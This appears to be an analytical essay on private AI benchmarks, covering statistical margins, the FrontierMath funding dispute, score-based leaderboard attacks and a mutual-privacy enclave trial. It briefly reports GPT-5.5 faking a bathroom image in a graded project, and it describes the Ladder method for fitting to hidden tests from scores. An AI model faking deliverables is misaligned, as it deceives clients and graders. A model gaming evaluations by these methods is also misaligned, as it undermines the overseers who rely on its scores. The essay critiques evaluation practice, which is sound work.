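| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | No | 4.7 |
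| CritPt v2, hard subset (science) | 10% | 40 | Yes | 4 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge) | 15% | 3,000 | Yes | 300, for accuracy |
| HLE-Diamond (reasoning and knowledge) | 10% | 1,000 | No | 100 |

The index contains more than 5,000 questions, but four small tests with a total of 308 tasks carry half the weight and largely determine its precision. Suppose the difference between two models' scores on a task has a standard deviation of 28 points, as it did for Opus 5.5 and Astra in Toptal's test. If AA-Briefcase behaves like the other tests, the 95% margin on the difference between two index scores is nearly 2 points. A model that leads the index by one point could therefore be worse than the other model, even on tasks of exactly these kinds.

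Artificial Analysis runs the index, but some of the private tests come from companies that sell products. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, and AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications. Readers can use Artificial Analysis's table to work out how much any one company's test can affect the total.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, created the Remote Labor Index. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 freelance projects, 230 of them private. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers, along with the finished work, for an average of $41 each. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Three people judge each piece of AI work, and the majority decides. The researchers report 94.4% agreement between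 judges, although high agreement is easier to achieve when nearly all the work is bad enough to reject.

One percentage point on this index is 2.4 projects. The paper describes scoring as based on the private set of 230 projects, but the published percentages fit a total of 240. For example, the first model to lead the index scored 2.5%, which is exactly six projects out of 240 but doesn't match any whole number of projects out of 230. The scores therefore seem to include the ten public projects. This hardly matters now, but it could if a later model trained on them.

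In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, or 38, 20 and 15 projects. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is significant even if the two models completed entirely different projects, since a 38–20 split has a p-value of about 0.03. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is not significant, however many projects both models completed. Even if Opus 4.8 completed every project that GPT-5.5 did, the split would be 5–0, with a p-value of 0.063.

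### Gaps that come from the setup

The three models in the July results worked under different conditions. The testers ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and allowed Fable 5 $150 per project but the others $50. They raised Fable 5's limit because it costs more per token and would otherwise have used up its budget on too many projects. This is a sensible way to measure what each model can do, but the published gap may overstate the difference that a client with $50 to spend per project would see.

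A second agent also criticised each draft, and the first agent revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out. A larger budget can therefore allow more rounds of revision.

The choice of judge can change the scores even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its average matched the human verdicts on four earlier models. On newer models, the automated judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with human scores of 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it greatly overstated how much work they could complete. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed.

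A score listed for one model may include work done by another. Anthropic's Fable models have safety filters that refuse some requests, which a fallback model can then take over. OpenAI lists Astra at 41.4% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.1 at 31.4%, with no note on the second figure. But according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Opus 5 completed steps that Fable 5.1 had refused in 260 of the 657 tasks, about 40% of the test. Zapier leaves this combination out of its rankings by business area because it is not directly comparable with single models.

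The published total allows a rough estimate of how much the fallback matters. A score of 31.4% is about 206 tasks. Opus 5 alone scored 26.9%, so suppose that the two models together solved that share of the 260 shared tasks, or 70 of them. Fable 5.1 then solved the other 136 by itself. Depending on the rule, its score would be

- 136/397 = 34%, counting only the tasks that it handled alone
- 206/657 = 31%, counting the combination as one system
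- 136/657 = 21%, counting every refusal as a failure

Astra leads in all three cases, by 7 to 21 points. The rule with fallback is the fairest for a customer whose software switches models automatically. The lowest score suits someone who uses Fable 5.1 alone, and the highest suits a researcher interested in the model's ability.

GDPx has the same difficulty with refusals. SemiAnalysis publishes a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields in which safety filters sometimes stop a model. At launch, the firm was pleased that this ranking matched its own impression of the models, but that is weak evidence for the ranking because the firm also chose which fields to leave out. Later in November, it switched the second ranking to partial credit, which helps to separate models in law and finance. The two rankings now differ in both fields and scoring, so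 readers can't tell by comparing them how much of any difference is due to the filters.

Limits on a model's work can affect its score as much as the filters do. OpenAI tested two of its models on 20 recent software vulnerabilities with a limit of 300 turns. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI notes that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra would still be far ahead, but its score would be about three times Sol's instead of seven.

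The same announcement gives each model's highest score across effort levels, which are settings for how long the model reasons. If five levels are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be 2.3 points too high on average. Testing a rival at only one level would therefore give the model tested at five an average advantage of 2.3 points. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the effort level beforehand, or by using some of the tasks to choose it and the rest to measure the score.

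### Whether private tests last longer

Private tasks are expensive to make and hard for outsiders to check, so their advantages have to outweigh these drawbacks. One hoped-for advantage is that they stay useful for longer than public ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 language model benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones.

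They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score too close together to tell apart. Their measure starts with the gap between the first and fifth models and divides it by the uncertainty of the difference. If R is the result, the worked examples in the paper follow the formula

saturation = e^(−R²)

Saturation is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%. The gap is 1 point and the stated uncertainty is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and saturation is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

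The uncertainty in this example is much larger than the usual formula would give, because it is the standard error for about 22 questions, the square root of 500. With the ordinary standard error for 500 questions, 0.7 points, saturation would be only 0.14. Some caution is reasonable because questions in a test often resemble each other, but the number of saturated benchmarks depends on which standard error is used.

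The formula for saturation affects one of the main findings, that larger tests are less saturated. A larger test has less uncertainty, so the formula gives it a lower saturation value than a smaller test with the same gap between the models.

A simpler weakness of the finding about private tests is that only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Of the 56 public benchmarks, 29 were saturated. Even if none of the four private ones had been, Fisher's exact test would have given a p-value of 0.11, so a count of saturated benchmarks could not have shown that private tests last longer. Akhtar and colleagues also compared the saturation values themselves and included privacy in a regression with age, size and other properties, but these analyses still included only four private tests.

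The study is better evidence that keeping a benchmark's questions secret does not guarantee that it will stay useful for long. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, had a saturation of 0.99 even though the top models scored only about 79%. The top five were within 1.1 points of each other, so the test had stopped separating them long before they could answer every question. Expert-written benchmarks did better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, which suggests that the quality and difficulty of the questions may matter more than secrecy. This comparison is also uncertain, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average.

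None of this shows that contamination is harmless or that private tests fail to prevent it. Models can reach the top of a private test by becoming good at the tasks, without having seen the questions. Contamination can also make a benchmark look less saturated. If one of five equal models trained on leaked answers and gained ten points, the gap between first and fifth would widen, and the saturation value would fall because the test would appear to separate the models better.

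## Who has access to the private questions

A private test hides its questions from the public, but often not from the companies whose models it tests. A company may own the questions because it paid for the test. More often, it receives them when someone tests its model, because most leading models run only on their makers' servers.

### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, when models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of the problems. The next month, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, scored just over 25%. According to Fortune (2025), the public did not learn until that day that OpenAI had paid for the test.

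A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test and owned all of them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

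Epoch also needed permission to name its sponsor. It asked before the November announcement but got an answer only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or could see them. It explained ownership and access in January 2025, after one of its contractors complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

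The holdout set offered less protection than it first seemed to. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, called it "unseen-by-OpenAI" in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to Epoch's fuller statement, OpenAI would get the 50 problems but not their solutions. With the problems, a company could pay mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar ones.

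Epoch was also still finishing the holdout set in January, so nobody could have used it to check the December score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But according to The Decoder, he wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score before running its own test on the holdout set.

Fifty problems can expose only a large unfair advantage. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions its maker has. If the holdout problems are equally hard, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

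√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) = 0.067

or 6.7 points. The model's score on the holdout set would have to be about 13 points lower before the gap was significant. That would catch a model that had memorised most of the answers, but not one that had gained five points.

### Why Epoch's own test gave 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. When Epoch ran it on 290 FrontierMath problems, it scored about 10%, below the 25% OpenAI had reported.

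Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or let the model compute for longer. Another possible explanation was that OpenAI had used an earlier version of the test with 180 problems. OpenAI added that the released o3 was not the model it had shown in December, because it had since tuned o3 for speed and everyday use. In December, OpenAI had said that the 25% required a great deal of computation, and its chart included a lower figure close to Epoch's.

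Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. If the scores correspond to 45 of 180 problems and 29 of 290, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, a quarter of the gap. But the model, the setup and the problems all changed at once, so the two scores can't show how much each change contributed. To find out, someone would have to run both versions of o3 on the same problems with the same settings.

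If anything, the gap suggests that OpenAI did not misuse the problems. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test. If it had trained o3 on them, the released version would probably have reproduced some and scored higher than 10%. OpenAI denied using the data to guide the development of o3, and Besiroglu wrote that there was a verbal agreement not to train on it. OpenAI also had little time to train on the problems, since Epoch had begun collecting them only a few months before the December presentation.

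OpenAI could run its models on the problems as often as it liked, study their mistakes and decide when to announce a score. Google and Anthropic had no such access. As Besiroglu described it, the agreement was that OpenAI would not train on the problems. A company can keep that promise and still use a test to choose between versions of a model, and outsiders can't check whether it has trained on the test or used it this way.

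Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) reports that the best models had reached 94% by September 2026, which is close to the test's ceiling. Whether o3 deserved 10% or 25% no longer matters for judging what AI can do in mathematics.

### How running a test gives the questions away

A developer can get a test's questions without owning the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a tester uses a developer's service, the developer receives the questions as plain text. When the test is a coding task for an agent, the developer may also receive the files the model opens and every command it runs.

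Khallad never showed readers the code for the four bugs, but Anthropic and OpenAI must have received whatever parts their models read. Anthropic had presumably received two of the bugs earlier, when Khallad tried them on older Claude models. The claim that Fable 5 had never seen the tests therefore depends partly on what Anthropic did with that code. The tests that decided the outcome were safer, because Khallad kept them away from the models.

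A developer can use questions even without an answer key, by paying experts to answer them or by training on a strong model's answers if most of those are right. A tester who asks another company's model to grade the results gives that company both the questions and the answer key.

The first comparison is the safest, because a finished model can't have trained on questions its maker hadn't yet received. Reusing the questions for the next generation of models is riskier, especially if only one of the companies has received them before. Suppose two equally good models compete on ten tasks with no ties, and one model is sure to win two of them because its maker trained it on those tasks. Its chance of winning at least eight rises from 5.5% to 14%.

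It is hard to say how often private questions leak this way. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 31 models on public mathematics tests, which they write found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the models. The study shows that developers don't always keep test questions out of training, but it doesn't measure how often questions leak from a private customer's account.

Testers have four common ways to limit the risk.

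| Protection | What it does | What the tester still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Forbid the developer to train on the questions or share them | That staff obey the terms and notice accidental copies |
| No-retention setting | Tells the developer's system not to store the questions | That the setting was on and covered every system involved |
| Single use | Retires the questions after one round of testing | That nobody saw them before that round |
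| Fresh questions | Tests only what nobody could have trained on | That the questions really are new, and as hard as the old ones |

Contracts can deter deliberate misuse of the questions, but a tester can enforce a contract only after discovering a breach. Training data is vast and secret, so an outsider is unlikely to find a few hundred stray questions in it. Even the developer's staff may not notice them.

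A no-retention setting protects better against accidents, because the company can't train on text it has deleted. But the tester can't check that the text was deleted, and not every company offers the setting for every model. That is why ARC Prize didn't test Fable 5 on its hidden puzzles, which left readers without a score.

Single-use questions and fresh questions require less trust in the developer, but someone has to write a new set for each round. A paired comparison requires two models to attempt the same tasks, so the tester has to run both in the same round, as First Proof does.

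A tester can also avoid the developer's servers by running the model on a private machine. Anyone can download an open-weight model and do this. NIST, the US standards agency, runs volunteers' models on hidden data in its own closed environment, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. But a company that sells access to a model has good reasons to keep its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, private. Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester who has received a leading model's weights just to protect a test.

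### Learning a hidden test from its scores

A developer can fit a model to private questions without anyone outside the testing organisation reading them, because each score shows whether the last change to the model helped on those questions. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied this problem for more than a decade and has written a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

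Avrim Blum and Hardt described an extreme case in *The Ladder* (2015). The attack works roughly like this on a hidden test with 100 yes-or-no questions:

1. Fill in an answer sheet at random and submit it. It will get about 50 answers right, but usually a few more or fewer.
2. If the score is below 50, reverse every answer on the sheet. After this step, the average sheet has about 54 right.
3. Repeat with many random sheets.
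4. Answer each question by a majority vote of all the sheets.

The final answers score about 66% with 25 sheets and about 79% with 101, even though the person who submitted them has never seen a question. The gain depends on the ratio of submissions to questions, so large tests are much harder to exploit. On a test with 10,000 questions, 101 sheets would raise the score only to about 53%.

Ordinary development can have an effect similar to submitting random guesses, though no serious developer does that. Suppose a team tries ten changes to its model. None improves the model, but each shifts its score on one hidden test by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the team keeps only the changes that raise the score, it gains an average of 0.8 points per change tried, or about 8 points in total. The gain would disappear on new questions. The team would not have cheated, and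 it may sincerely believe that it has improved the model.

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that releases less information. It shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team learns nothing from most random changes. Hardt, Cynthia Dwork and others developed another method, which adds random noise to the scores for a similar reason.

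In practice, the damage is often smaller than the theory allows. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, including Hardt, examined more than 100 machine learning competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little evidence that entrants had substantially fitted their models to the hidden data. This finding is more reassuring for tests with thousands of questions than for a private set of 50.

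How often the developer gets a score also matters. A tester who publishes one result for each released model gives the developer very little information. A developer that owns the questions, as OpenAI does with most of FrontierMath, can score hundreds of versions without telling anyone. A tester who privately scores many unreleased versions for a developer gives it the same opportunity, and also lets it report results selectively.

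### A test that neither side could copy

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced a trial meant to keep the questions hidden from the developer and the model hidden from the testers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, had argued that outside testing needs to protect both developers' secrets and testers' hidden questions.

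Two organizations ran separate tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on audits of AI companies, ran the first. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

AVERI's questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. They belong to the reserve set of its AILuminate safety test, and no model had processed that set before. The questions are designed to get a model to help with things such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks or violent crime, and a good model refuses. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. Google kept control of the weights.

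The two sides used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read it. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a simple program, check that the enclave is running exactly that program, and each enter a number. The enclave outputs who is richer and deletes the numbers.

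Testing a language model is harder, because each side also has code that it wants to hide. The method has these steps:

1. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special control over it.
2. The chip produces a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key built in at the factory. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects. This is called attestation.
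3. Google uploads the model and the code that runs it. The tester uploads the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. A side may black out trade secrets, but a program then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whomever they have agreed on.

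The attestation gives the tester evidence that the enclave is running the agreed software and will not pass the questions on, and it gives Google evidence that the tester will get the model's answers but not its weights. This evidence is strong as long as the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip don't work together to defeat it.

That condition is awkward here, because Google was both the owner of the model and the company that ran the computer. Trask and colleagues also report that the trial fell short of their own design in three ways:

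- Google could not rewrite all of the model's code with open-source parts in time, so AVERI could not inspect all of it and the program could not check all the hidden parts. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because each build uses private keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

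Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that Google cannot see the questions. The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google would have had to subvert the system on purpose to see them. This is still better than sending questions to an ordinary service, because it makes an accidental leak into the training data very unlikely, and accidents are probably the more common danger.

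### One small model and no published score

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was a modest choice, since Google had released it a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model of its family and it ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Leading models need many chips working together, and the partners have not yet shown that the method works for those. The trial was still a big step up from the 2024 one. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AISI used the long-outdated GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset in that earlier trial. OpenMined is the nonprofit that wrote the software connecting the two sides.

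The partners published no score for Gemini. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Carly Tryens explains in AVERI's report that AVERI gave Google a confidential account of its findings, mostly in words, with some small-scale figures. The technical report also omits the number of questions. Readers have learned that the method can work, but nothing about the model's safety.

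They have also learned little about the money and work involved. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, based on NVIDIA's 2023 measurements. They say that legal agreements and code review took the most effort, but give no hours or prices. AVERI took no payment for its work. MINT Research reports that AVERI refuses money from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. Half of the technical report's 30 authors work at Google, which is natural for a joint engineering project but makes the report less independent as an assessment.

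The name "double-blind" can also mislead. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real treatment, so their expectations can't influence the result. Here, AVERI's graders almost certainly knew they were grading Gemini, and "double-blind" refers to what each side could see of the other's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues' term, "mutual privacy", fits this trial better. First Proof's referees were closer to being blind in the medical sense, because they didn't know which system had written a proof.

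### Why access is not enough

An enclave keeps questions private whether or not they are good. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the questions to be clear and easy to grade, so they differ from what real users ask. MLCommons also warns that results vary considerably with the choice of questions and with errors in automatic grading. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, which avoids automatic grading errors but introduces human judgement.

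The number of questions matters as much in a private test as in an open one. If a model gives no harmful answers to 20 questions, it could still give harmful answers to as many as 14% of similar questions, at 95% confidence. With 100 questions the limit is 3%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. A reader who knows only that a trusted tester had secure access can't tell which limit applies.

Attestation also doesn't show that the model in the enclave behaves like the one customers use, because a public service may add filters, instructions and tools. A tester could check by sending a few harmless questions to both and comparing the answers.

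Brookings makes the general point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which discusses how to make the results of outside evaluations useful now that several AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements and thinks well of the assessors, but notes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

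Better access would not solve everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can't yet verify much about the risk of losing control of AI, because companies rarely make precise claims and there are no settled methods for testing them. It is often hard to tell whether a model does well on a safety test because it is safe or because it learned in training to do well on such tests. An enclave can keep the exact questions out of training, but it can't stop a developer from training on similar ones.

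Comparisons of ability, such as "model A solves more of these tasks than model B", are easier to check. An enclave could be especially useful for them. Two companies could each load a model into it, and a tester could run both models on the same private tasks without showing the tasks to either company. The tester could then reuse the tasks on the next generation of models, which would allow paired comparisons across years. Repeated scores would still let the companies fit their models to the test, so the tester would have to limit how many results each company receives and how detailed they are. Even a confidential report that quotes no questions can help a company do this if it describes its model's failures.

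None of this requires the tester to keep the results secret. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) advises evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust their findings. AVERI and Google could have published the number of questions in each category, the grading rules and the number of harmful answers without revealing any questions. They would have to agree to do so next time, because the enclave releases results only to the parties they choose.
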